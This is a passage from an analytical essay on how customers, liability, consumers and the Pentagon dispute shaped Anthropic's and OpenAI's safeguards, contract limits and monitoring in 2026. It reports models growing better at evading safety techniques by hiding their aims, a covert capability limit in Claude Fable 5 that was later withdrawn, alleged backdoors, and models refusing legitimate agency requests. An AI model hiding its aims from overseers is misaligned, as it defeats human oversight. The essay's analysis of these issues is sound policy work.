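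The bank got most of what it wanted. But as Popular AI pointed out when the plan was first reported, moving a compulsory record to the customer's cloud doesn't eliminate it. A bank that objects to any copy would still have a problem.

Anthropic can still detect attacks spread over many requests, but it gave up the ability to have its own staff read the conversations. A bank has good reason to investigate an alert about stolen passwords, but it may be slower to investigate one of its own employees for attacking another organisation. Anthropic also promised eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until the new system was ready, so it waived its earlier retention requirement for them for about twelve weeks before the public test. Customers clearly changed Anthropic's practice, first weakening a safeguard for a time and then getting a version of it that more companies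 could accept.

### How a demand reaches rivals

Businesses comparing suppliers can send them all the same questionnaire. A supplier that gives an unusually bad answer may lose many sales over that answer, and its sales staff will hear about it repeatedly. Once one supplier offers a protection, buyers can also cite that offer when negotiating with the others.

OpenAI seems to have faced the same demand for private monitoring. The American Bazaar's *OpenAI unveils new safety system to prevent misuse of customer data* (2026) described OpenAI's system, Private Safety Processing, on 20 August, twelve days before Anthropic announced its own. The companies were probably responding to similar customers, since neither had much time to copy the other.

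Copyright indemnities spread in a similar way in 2023. Businesses worried that authors or artists might sue them for using AI-generated text and images. In September, Microsoft promised to defend customers of its Copilot products against such claims if they used the built-in filters. Google made a similar promise in October, OpenAI in November and Anthropic in December. All four did so within about four months, while most of the industry took much longer to publish safety frameworks.

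### Losses that fall on other people

Copyright owners can sue business customers that use AI, so those customers have a selfish reason to care about copyright owners' interests. Many other people whom AI could harm have no practical way to make either the customer or the developer pay.

Suppose a safeguard would cost a developer $10 million a year. It would save customers an expected $4 million in losses, such as stolen data and interrupted work, and save other people an expected $30 million, perhaps by preventing criminals from using the model to attack hospitals. (An expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability.) The safeguard is worth having because it prevents an expected $34 million in losses for $10 million. But customers would pay at most $4 million for it, so the developer would lose at least $6 million.

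Liability changes this by making the developer pay for some of the harm to others. If the developer pays a share p of those losses, the safeguard saves it $30 million × p, on top of the $4 million it can charge customers. The safeguard then covers its $10 million cost if 4 + 30p ≥ 10, which means p must be at least 0.2.

| Developer's liability for harm to others | Benefit to the developer | Gain or loss after the $10 million cost |
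|---|---|---|
| None | $4 million | −$6 million |
| One tenth of the losses | $7 million | −$3 million |
| One fifth of the losses | $10 million | 0 |
| All of the losses | $34 million | +$24 million |

Liability can encourage safety even when it falls on the customer instead of the developer. If patients can sue a hospital for harm caused by an AI model, their losses become the hospital's losses too, so it will pay more for a safer model. Either way, liability works poorly if victims can't find out what harmed them or prove who was responsible.

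Liability also works poorly for catastrophes. The $30 million might represent a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of a $300 billion disaster. A developer with only $50 billion can't pay more than that, so its expected liability is only $5 million a year. The safeguard would then bring it $9 million in benefits but cost $10 million, so the developer would still lose money on it even though the law makes it fully liable.

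Insurance can help if the insurer can check for the safeguard and charges less to developers that have it. In the example, a discount of more than $6 million a year would be enough. If the insurer can't tell careful developers from careless ones, it will charge them the same premium, and an insured developer will have little financial reason to protect strangers. Insurers may also be unable to cover the largest losses. Anthropic warned investors that losses from a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of the whole insurance industry, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

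Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, thinks AI companies should have to account for these outside losses. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) argues that Anthropic told investors what AI might cost them but not how its products might harm everyone else. He proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", and points to a register of 103 AI risks that he compiled with Oxfam. His examples include a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged and a Polish doctor who lost skills by relying on an algorithm. Anthropic didn't make those systems, so investors can't use the register to judge how much harm Claude has caused. It does show that AI failures often harm people other than the buyer.

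### What buyers pay for

Research on why businesses choose a model supplier is limited, and much of it comes from investors. Menlo Ventures, a venture-capital firm that owns part of Anthropic, surveyed 150 technical leaders in 2025. It found that 11% had switched suppliers in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier. Performance was the main reason for changing models. A contractual right to leave may therefore give customers less power than it appears to, at least until a competitor offers something noticeably better.

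Menlo estimated from a later survey of 495 American decision-makers that Anthropic had 40% of business spending on access to language models at the end of 2025, compared with 27% for OpenAI and 21% for Google. Menlo has a financial interest in those figures, and the market has grown enormously since. Anthropic's lead came largely from programming, where its models were especially good, so it may not show that customers were rewarding safety.

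Experiments on privacy offer better evidence about what individuals will pay for protection. In *What Is Privacy Worth?* (2013), Acquisti, John and Loewenstein gave gift cards to shoppers at a mall. Some received an anonymous $10 card and could exchange it for a $12 card that linked their purchases to their name. About 52% kept the anonymous card. Others received the $12 card first and could exchange it for the anonymous one, but only about 10% did, even though both groups were choosing between the same two cards.

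If people treat AI safeguards similarly, many will accept a small cost for a protection that is included by default, but few will look for one themselves. This gives developers some power, because they choose the default. But the shoppers were protecting their own information, and they might have paid less to protect someone else's.

Anthropic's large customers have more bargaining power than individual consumers. About 250 of them each spent more than $10 million with the company in the year to the end of September 2026, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). A customer of that size can afford experts to examine a model, and Anthropic would notice if it left. But the examination would protect outsiders only if the customer cared about them.

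### Consumers after the Pentagon dispute

In late February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Trump administration told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for classified networks. These events gave consumers a widely reported difference between two similar products, so comparing consumer behaviour before and after them provides a rough natural experiment.

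Axios reported that Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store download chart within days. Sensor Tower, a company that tracks app use, estimated that Claude's US downloads roughly doubled in two days, rising 37% on Friday 27 February and another 51% on Saturday. About four times as many Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app on Saturday as on Friday, and downloads of it fell 13%.

These are large changes, but they don't mean that most ChatGPT users left. OpenAI had just reported about 900 million weekly users worldwide, and only a small fraction normally uninstall the app on any given day. Apple's chart measures recent downloads, so the top app can have far fewer regular users than the one below it. Someone who installed Claude that weekend may have kept using ChatGPT too, or stopped using Claude a week later.

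Other things besides the dispute also changed in February. Anthropic had released two new Claude models and run Super Bowl advertisements mocking the idea of ads in chatbots, and OpenAI had begun testing ads in ChatGPT. News coverage of the dispute also introduced Claude to people who had never heard of it. Some people may have downloaded it out of curiosity or because they disliked President Trump. Others may have been angry at OpenAI for working with the military, and if so, any competitor might have benefited.

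A comparison with Google's Gemini could help distinguish these explanations. If Gemini's downloads rose as much as Claude's, people were probably more interested in leaving OpenAI than in rewarding Anthropic. Comparing countries with heavy and light news coverage would help show the effect of publicity. Neither comparison would show whether people were responding to the limits themselves or to a company standing up to the government.

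Consumers also responded to only one kind of safety. Anthropic had weakened its promise to delay dangerous models that same week, yet Claude still reached the top of the chart. A public argument about surveillance and weapons is much easier to follow than a revision to a long safety framework. The episode suggests that consumers may reward a visible refusal, but it gives little reason to expect them to monitor a developer's testing or security.

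It isn't possible to tell from Anthropic's sales how long the effect lasted. Refusing the Pentagon clearly didn't stop the company from growing, since its sales were about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third. Growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, according to figures from Nolan (2026), *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, and Rijo. But a fading consumer protest could explain very little of that slowdown, because most of the money came from businesses that pay for usage, and a heavy programming customer can spend more in a day than a consumer subscriber spends in a year.

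### What Anthropic tells investors about safety

Companies that want to sell shares to the public in the United States must describe what might go wrong. Anthropic used about 69,800 words for this and Meta used 15,600, according to Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. These warnings also help protect a company if investors later sue it for hiding something, so they are better evidence of what Anthropic's lawyers think could happen than of what its customers have done.

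Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also warned that its models were getting better at evading some safety techniques, including by hiding their aims, which could make it harder to measure whether they behave as intended. Mowshowitz thinks the company still played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because it wanted to look as much like a normal business as possible.

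In November, Anthropic added that AI might soon speed up the company's research enough to meet a threshold in its safety framework. Rijo explains that meeting the threshold would bring extra safety rules into force.

Shareholders will have limited power to remove those rules. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company organised by its founders will have 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the board. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated public purpose. These arrangements allow its leaders to turn down some profitable sales but don't require them to, and they don't stop customers from buying less.

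Anthropic told investors that the Pentagon dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" whatever the courts decide, and that customers might delay or cancel purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. A defence contractor, for instance, might choose not to use Claude to avoid trouble with the Pentagon. So the refusal that attracted consumers could drive away some businesses. Anthropic's rapid growth suggests that any such losses were small compared with new demand, at least through September.

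Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-June, less than four months after the dispute became public, the Pentagon claimed to have moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models. The Pentagon also announced that it would stop depending on a single AI supplier. A customer with several suppliers can more easily replace one that refuses a particular use, so the refusal is less likely to change what the customer does.

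## How contract terms and technical safeguards limit what a customer may do

Anthropic and the Pentagon had a dispute over a few lines in a contract. A developer can also limit what a customer does with its model in other ways, such as by training the model to refuse certain requests or by ending the contract. These limits differ in who controls them and in whether anyone would find out if the customer ignored them.

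### Usage policies, exceptions and contract clauses

The developer writes its own usage policy and can change it. Anthropic's customers agree not to use Claude for "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), an August ruling in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits over its designation as a supply-chain risk. A policy like this mainly restrains customers who want to keep their access. The developer may learn of a breach through its own monitoring or a complaint, but a customer who doesn't expect to be caught has little reason to comply.

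Governments need exceptions to usage rules because some of an intelligence agency's ordinary work would get a private customer banned. By January 2026, Anthropic's policy for Pentagon work allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. The companies that provided Claude to the Pentagon through their platforms agreed to this policy, so an analyst using the model might never have read it.

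A written exception does not help a customer if the model still refuses the request. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with the agency and outside partners to fix this.

A developer can also grant exceptions case by case, but this involves it in the customer's decisions. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, told the court that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the remaining limits. Michael described this as Anthropic asking for a role in approving operations. The district court found no evidence that the company had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. Still, a commander who needs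 an answer within minutes can't depend on a supplier to respond in time.

A negotiated contract is harder to change than a usage policy because neither side can rewrite it alone. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them. On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

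The customer's lawyers will usually decide what such a clause allows. A stricter clause gives the developer more grounds to object, but the developer still has to find out what the customer did. The district court described Anthropic's limits on Pentagon use as purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't directly see how the department used its model.

### Training, filters and monitoring

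The developer decides what to train a model to refuse, and that training stays with the model wherever it is deployed, including on a classified network. In its September 2026 ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, said that Anthropic trains Claude not to help make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. The court also said that Anthropic trains Claude to follow its constitution, whose principles include respect for privacy and political freedom.

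Training works best when the harm is clear from the request itself. A request for help making nerve gas is alarming whoever sends it. But if an analyst asks a model to match two lists of phone locations, the model may have no way to tell whether the phones belong to Americans or whether a judge has approved the search. Even with training, a model sometimes refuses a legitimate request or complies with one it should refuse. Users may complain about a wrongful refusal, but they have no reason to report getting forbidden help.

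On the commercial version of Claude, filters and monitors can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national-security customers, had only a monitor that scored prompts for risk. The monitor couldn't block anything, and Anthropic couldn't read the scores. If an agency broke Anthropic's rules, only the government or its contractors would have had the scores that might reveal it.

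Monitoring also requires people to review alerts. Suppose government staff send a model a million requests a day, and 100 of them belong to a forbidden surveillance project. A filter that flags 90% of those and 0.1% of the rest will produce 90 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones. Reviewers then have to read about 1,090 requests a day and know enough about each office's work to pick out the 90.

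### Where the model runs, and who works with the customer

If a model runs on a remote server, the developer may be able to monitor it, change the filters or cut off access. In "edge" deployment, a copy runs on the customer's own equipment, such as a laptop, a vehicle or a weapon. This copy can work without a connection to the developer, who may then have no way to monitor or stop it.

Running a model in the cloud helps the developer limit what a customer does only if the contract also lets the developer run safeguards there. Claude Gov ran on partners' platforms, and Anthropic couldn't view the Pentagon's prompts.

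Developers can also send staff to work with the customer. Unlike a filter, these staff can ask what a project is for, and they may notice that a tool built for one purpose is now being used for another. But when the customer is a government, it decides who gets a security clearance and which projects they may see. Staff may also hesitate to accuse a customer of breaking the rules if their daily work depends on its cooperation.

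A developer's last resort is to terminate the contract, but it must first know about a breach, and termination may come too late to undo the harm. A developer that controls the server can cut off access, while one that has handed over a copy of the model can stop supplying new versions and go to court. Either way, stopping abruptly could disrupt military operations unrelated to the breach. Amodei repeatedly offered to help move the Pentagon to another supplier, which would have avoided such a disruption but given up much of the leverage of threatening to leave.

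### Anthropic's two prohibitions

Anthropic had different reasons for refusing to allow mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

Anthropic thought surveillance law was out of date. The US government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. A single record may reveal very little, and analysts could never have gone through all of them by hand. Amodei argued that powerful AI could automatically combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and do so for the whole population. In emails to Michael, he also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Anthropic didn't object to lawful foreign intelligence work.

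Anthropic's main concern about weapons was reliability. Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate both selecting and engaging targets. He accepted that the country might eventually need them, and he supported the partly autonomous weapons that Ukraine uses. But he thought current models made too many mistakes to run fully autonomous ones, and that without proper oversight such weapons couldn't match the judgement of trained soldiers. The Pentagon didn't accept Anthropic's offer to help make them more reliable.

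Better technology could therefore remove much of Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons, whereas it would make the surveillance problem worse.

The two prohibitions had the advantage of not depending on the law. If Congress or the Pentagon allowed a kind of mass surveillance, Anthropic's contract would still forbid it. But somebody had to decide what counted as "mass" surveillance or "lethal autonomous warfare", and the two sides could disagree at a bad moment. The D.C. Circuit pointed to a dispute over whether the prohibitions covered an overseas military operation that had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work as needed. The district court considered the episode less serious. An Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation, but the company did nothing to stop it, and Amodei later confirmed that he had no objection.

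### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached its agreement for classified work on 27 February 2026. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which OpenAI published the next day, lists three uses the company would not support: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions, such as those made by "social credit" systems, which score citizens on their behaviour. OpenAI also published parts of the contract and added language on surveillance to it on 2 March.

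The contract wording is narrower than those three promises. It lets the department use the system for "all lawful purposes". It forbids using the system to direct autonomous weapons independently, but only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The ban on high-stakes decisions covers only those for which the same rules require a human's approval.

| | Anthropic's terms before the dispute | OpenAI's agreement |
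|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A usage policy for national-security work | "All lawful purposes" |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with commercially bought data (added 2 March) |
| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where existing rules require human control |
| Other automated decisions | Not one of the two prohibitions | No high-stakes decisions where existing rules require human approval |
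| Monitoring | A limited monitor whose scores Anthropic couldn't read | Safeguards that OpenAI runs and updates |
| Developer's staff | Answered feedback from the department's testers | Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances |

OpenAI said its agreement had more protections than any earlier agreement for classified AI, including Anthropic's. It criticised other developers for weakening their technical safeguards on national-security work and relying mainly on usage policies. According to the district court, Anthropic's monitor for Claude Gov could not block a request or report it to the company, which supports part of that criticism. OpenAI says it runs and updates its own classifiers (programs that sort requests by type), which let it check independently that the department is respecting the limits.

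In an internal memo that reached the press, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". OpenAI had just won the work that his own company was losing, but it is still reasonable to ask how much protection remains if the technical safeguards miss something and the department's lawyers read the contract in the department's favour.

### Commercially bought data about Americans

Suppose a military office buys a year of phone-app location records covering millions of Americans and asks an OpenAI model to find everyone who regularly visited a particular building.

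OpenAI's original wording might have allowed this. It required the handling of private information to comply with the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches, and with several surveillance laws and directives. It also ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. The office could have argued that openly sold data wasn't private, or that its internal rules constrained the monitoring.

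Existing law would not have closed this gap. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology, both civil-liberties groups, supported Anthropic in the appeals court. Their lawyers argue in *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) that no federal statute stops agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant or court order to get. They add that intelligence agencies take a narrow view of constitutional protection for public data and for data people have shared with companies. They were discussing the law in general, not OpenAI's contract, but a contract that depends on the law has the same gaps.

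The language OpenAI added on 2 March is much stronger. It prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with commercially acquired "personal or identifiable information". On a natural reading, this forbids the search in the example. It also covers the kind of data purchase Amodei had cited to explain why existing law was inadequate.

The ban applies to "deliberate" or "intentional" surveillance, so the office might say it was looking for foreign agents and picked up Americans by accident. It might also say that records listing phones by number rather than name aren't identifiable, although a phone that is at the same address every night is often easy to connect to a person.

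A government lawyer could also argue that the addition bans only surveillance that was already illegal, because it opens with "Consistent with applicable laws". That argument seems weak because buying the data is generally legal, so under that reading the specific mention of bought data would have almost no effect.

OpenAI also said the department had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. Those agencies are likely to have the strongest interest in large-scale data analysis. But OpenAI reported the assurance in its own words, and the contract language it published doesn't include it.

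### Weapons that policy allows to act without human control

OpenAI's contract cites the 25 January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons. That version defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The directive doesn't ban such weapons. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it requires senior officials to review many new autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

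People can exercise "appropriate" judgement without approving each shot. A ship may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, so its crew may switch on an automatic defence that fires without further approval. OpenAI's contract also mentions the directive's requirement for rigorous testing in realistic conditions, but a weapon can pass such tests and still operate without human approval of each strike.

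Suppose the Pentagon approves a drone that searches a defined area and picks its own targets. Department policy requires an officer to launch it, but nobody has to approve each strike. Anthropic's prohibition would probably rule out using Claude to choose the targets. OpenAI's clause might not, because it applies only where the rules require human control, so it gives the least protection when the Pentagon has decided that human control is unnecessary.

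OpenAI answers that the drone would need a model on board, and it has agreed only to cloud deployment. That restriction is an obstacle for a drone that has to keep fighting after it loses its radio link, but less so for a weapon with a reliable connection, which could receive instructions from a distant server. A cloud model could also produce a list of targets for another system to attack, and the two sides might disagree about whether the model had "directed" the weapon.

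Besides relying on cloud deployment, OpenAI expects its classifiers and cleared staff to prevent such uses, and says it is confident that these uses can't happen. But if its safeguards blocked the use of its models in a weapon that was legal and allowed by policy, the department could complain that OpenAI had promised to permit all lawful purposes. OpenAI could reply that it had kept "full discretion" over its safeguards. It is unclear from the published contract language which argument would prevail.

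The company's staff may not be able to settle the matter either. On 3 March, Sam Altman discussed employees who might approve of one military operation and object to another. "You don't get to weigh in on that," he told them, according to a CNBC transcript quoted by Techdirt. The remark suggests that OpenAI has placed engineers there to check how the system works, with no say over which operations it serves, though it doesn't prevent them from reporting a breach of the contract.

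### If the Pentagon changes its policy

OpenAI says its contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so the department must keep following the current rules even if it later changes them. By its account, the company's limits would not loosen if a future version of Directive 3000.09 dropped the requirement for human judgement over some class of weapon.

The published wording gives this some support because it cites the directive by date, which suggests that the 2023 version continues to apply. But the dated reference is in the sentence about testing. The sentence about human control refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy", and the surveillance terms mention "applicable" directives, both without a date. A government lawyer could argue that these words mean the rules in force when the department uses the system, since the parties fixed a rule to a date elsewhere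 in the same paragraph and could have done so here.

An unpublished part of the contract might support OpenAI's position, such as a clause freezing all the rules as of February 2026. Without such a clause, OpenAI's explanation is useful evidence of what it thought it had agreed to, but the government could say it understood the words differently. A sentence saying that later changes to the rules don't expand the permitted uses would have removed most of the doubt.

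Freezing the rules also preserves their weaknesses. If the 2023 directive already allowed a particular autonomous weapon, OpenAI's clause would go on allowing it. The same is true of surveillance, apart from the extra protection OpenAI obtained on 2 March. Anthropic avoided this problem by naming the uses it wouldn't support, whether or not the government had forbidden them.

### Why outsiders can't check classified use

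A company that breaks a rule about customer data may face an auditor, a journalist or a lawsuit. On a classified network, most people who might discover a violation don't have access. Even a cleared OpenAI researcher who finds one can't legally describe the details to the public, but could report it to the company's cleared managers, a government watchdog or a congressional committee with access to classified information. Whether anyone else heard about it would depend largely on the people who received the report.

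Suing is also difficult. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected a lawsuit by lawyers, journalists and human-rights groups who believed the government was intercepting their communications, because they couldn't show that interception was certain enough to give them a right to sue. Someone whose records pass through a secret AI system would face a similar difficulty. The ACLU and CDT argue more generally that the means of enforcing existing privacy protections are weak and open to abuse.

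OpenAI's classifiers would give the company some information that Anthropic didn't have. But a classifier checks requests and responses, and the purpose behind them may be explained in a separate document or a conversation between officers. It also can't track a response after someone copies it into another system. For example, an agency might use a model's harmless-looking summary to decide whom to watch.

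A developer often can't tell why a military customer made a request. Wei and Shu point out that the customer, in turn, may be unable to work out why the model withheld or changed an answer, because only the developer fully understands its training and filters. If a model fails during an operation, each side could suspect the other without being able to prove much.

### Whether a supplier can change a model after delivery

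The Pentagon's original case against Anthropic relied heavily on the claim that the company could interfere with Claude during a war. In a four-page memo dated 2 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable the model or alter its behaviour during an operation. He also mentioned "backdoors" and said Claude could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

The district court found no evidence of such access. Anthropic's role in deploying Claude on Pentagon systems ended when it gave the model to the department or a contractor. After that, the model did not change, and the company could not "access, alter, or shut down" it. By the time of the ruling, the government had largely abandoned its argument about access. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

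The D.C. Circuit, applying a different and broader law, paid more attention to what Anthropic does before delivery. Anthropic had said it had no backdoor or remote "kill switch". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the court answered that Anthropic influences Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the Pentagon can't use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". The court also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users.

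At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, suggested that the kill switch wasn't essential to the government's case. Even without one, he said, the department had a concern because "the model is unpredictable". *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (Axios, 2026) noted that this problem isn't unique to Anthropic. But the ruling singled out Anthropic, finding that the department "reasonably feared" the company might design Claude to withhold functions the military considered necessary (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

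The two courts' accounts of the technical facts are compatible. Anthropic couldn't change a model it had delivered, but it could decide how the next one behaved. It is less clear how well the Pentagon could protect itself by testing the new version and refusing to install it.

The district court thought these protections were substantial. Anthropic can't patch Claude like ordinary software, so an update means replacing the whole model. Before a replacement, the department and outside cloud companies test the new model with prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with people's answers and an established baseline. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests, and the department can keep the old model if it doesn't like the results.

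But a test covers only the situations that somebody thought to include. A model may handle 1,000 practice requests well and then refuse an unusual one during a crisis. Keeping the old model also becomes a greater disadvantage as better ones appear. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) argues that the Pentagon needs AI systems that work on the day it buys them and that it can have modified and upgraded later.

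A developer can turn a contract term into a technical limit when it releases a new model. Anthropic's terms of service already forbade customers to use Claude to develop competing models. When the company released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added safeguards that made the model less effective at some work on building frontier AI. It said this would avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Willison's title, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, suggests that users might not have realised that the safeguards were limiting the model's help. Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic retreated from the covert limit the day after the release.

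That episode supports the appeals court's view that a developer can add restrictions from one version to the next. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic would secretly sabotage military work, because the company described the safeguard in a public document and applied it to a commercial model that hadn't gone through the Pentagon's tests. A customer worried about such changes would want advance notice of new restrictions. It would also want the right to keep or return to an earlier version, which Wei and Shu recommend.

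The same concern applies to OpenAI, which has more control over a deployed system than Anthropic had. Anthropic could not have changed how Claude behaved unless the Pentagon installed a new model, whereas OpenAI says it can update its classifiers while the Pentagon is using the service.

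## How a government customer can override a supplier's limits

A business that dislikes a supplier's usage restriction can ask for better terms or buy elsewhere. A government can also punish the supplier in ways no business can, such as by banning other companies from using the supplier's products in their government contracts. The Pentagon did this to Anthropic in March 2026.

### When each side gives way

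A buyer will accept a restriction if it costs less than switching supplier. Suppose a restriction costs a defence ministry $30 million a year because staff must do some work without the model. Moving to a rival would cost a one-time $40 million for testing, training and new software. The rival's model is also less capable, which would cost another $25 million a year. Over two years, the restriction costs $60 million and switching costs $90 million, so the ministry accepts the restriction.

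If the rival's model improves until its weaker performance costs the ministry only $5 million a year, switching costs $50 million over two years and the ministry leaves. The ministry might also leave if it plans further ahead, because it pays for the move only once. Over ten years, the restriction costs $300 million and switching costs $290 million, even if the rival never improves.

A supplier drops a restriction when keeping it would lose the company more profit than the restriction is worth to it. That worth can reflect the company's principles and the risk that giving in might lead employees to resign or customers to think less of it. If a contract would bring $80 million in profit over two years and the company values the restriction at $150 million, it will give up the contract.

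Suppose the government also threatens a ban that would cost the company $1 billion in profit from other customers. The company has to consider how likely the ban is to take effect, since officials may be bluffing and a court may block it.

| Chance that the ban takes effect | Expected cost of refusing | Value of the restriction | Company's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $80 million | $150 million | Refuse |
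| 5% | $130 million | $150 million | Refuse |
| 7% | $150 million | $150 million | Either |
| 30% | $380 million | $150 million | Give in |

A company willing to lose the contract still gives in once the ban has more than a 7% chance of taking effect. Courts can change that chance, so they matter a great deal to this kind of bargaining, even though they rarely decide what a government buys.

Carrying out a threat to ban a supplier that has refused may cost the government money too, and the government gains nothing from that supplier in return. But the ban may discourage other suppliers from asking for restrictions. Suppose the ban causes $100 million of disruption, and four other developers are each considering a restriction that would cost the government $60 million. If the ban persuades two of them not to ask, it saves the government $120 million, more than the $100 million it cost.

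Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, but the company told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that the full set of government measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

### Anthropic's position before the dispute

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and it was at first the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks. Anthropic's clearance to support classified projects had followed 18 months of vetting, so a competitor with an equally good model couldn't replace Claude immediately.

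Anthropic's terms of use for the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare throughout this period. Officials did not identify Anthropic as a supply-chain risk before March 2026, and the company said government customers had given only positive feedback on Claude's performance, apart from the negotiations over these limits. The two limits had probably not hindered the Pentagon much so far, but officials may have expected them to hinder it more as the models improved.

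According to Anthropic's account in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the Pentagon began insisting on "all lawful uses" in September 2025. Anthropic gave way on everything except two limits, so the Pentagon got most of what it asked for while it still had no other frontier model on its classified networks.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, and Dario Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language from early December until 4 March. The district court described the private negotiations as consistently respectful.

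### The question about the Venezuela operation

An Anthropic executive asked a Pentagon software contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive overseas operation. The two sides' court statements don't establish exactly what the executive asked. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic gave the court media reports that identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, by US forces on 3 January 2026.

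According to Michael, Anthropic had questioned a use that its existing terms clearly allowed, and did so during active military operations. He wrote that he now had "material doubts" about whether the company might shut its software off. A commander who relies on a model needs to know that it will stay available throughout a mission.

Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use, and he later said publicly that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation. According to the media reports, however, the company had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role.

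The executive might have been worried about whether Claude could do the task, whether the operation was legal, or something else. The Pentagon's records don't establish which. Michael also didn't identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use. The episode is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic would interfere with an operation, though the question understandably alarmed the customer, since Anthropic's contract contained two prohibitions.

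The Pentagon had demanded "all lawful uses" about four months before the Venezuela episode, so the episode can't have started the dispute. It may have made officials less willing to compromise.

### From Hegseth's order to Anthropic's refusal

On 9 January, six days after the operation, Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include "any lawful use" terms. The order appeared in his memo under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Until then, the Pentagon could have quietly given Anthropic an exception, but doing so now would contradict a public order and encourage other suppliers to ask for their own.

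Anthropic also made its position more public. In January, Amodei published an essay that called for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and in February he discussed the subject with the *New York Times*. Newspapers began reporting on the negotiations. The publicity made it more embarrassing for either side to back down.

Hegseth met Amodei and other Anthropic representatives on 24 February. According to the company's head of policy, whose account the government didn't dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he added that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it.

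Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". He said that if the company refused, the Pentagon would immediately designate it a supply-chain risk and keep it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or any other agency.

Hegseth also warned that the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and make the company supply Claude without the two restrictions. The act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the president make companies prioritise government orders needed for national defence. It was unclear whether the law allowed this use. If it did, Anthropic could no longer keep its limits by refusing to sell.

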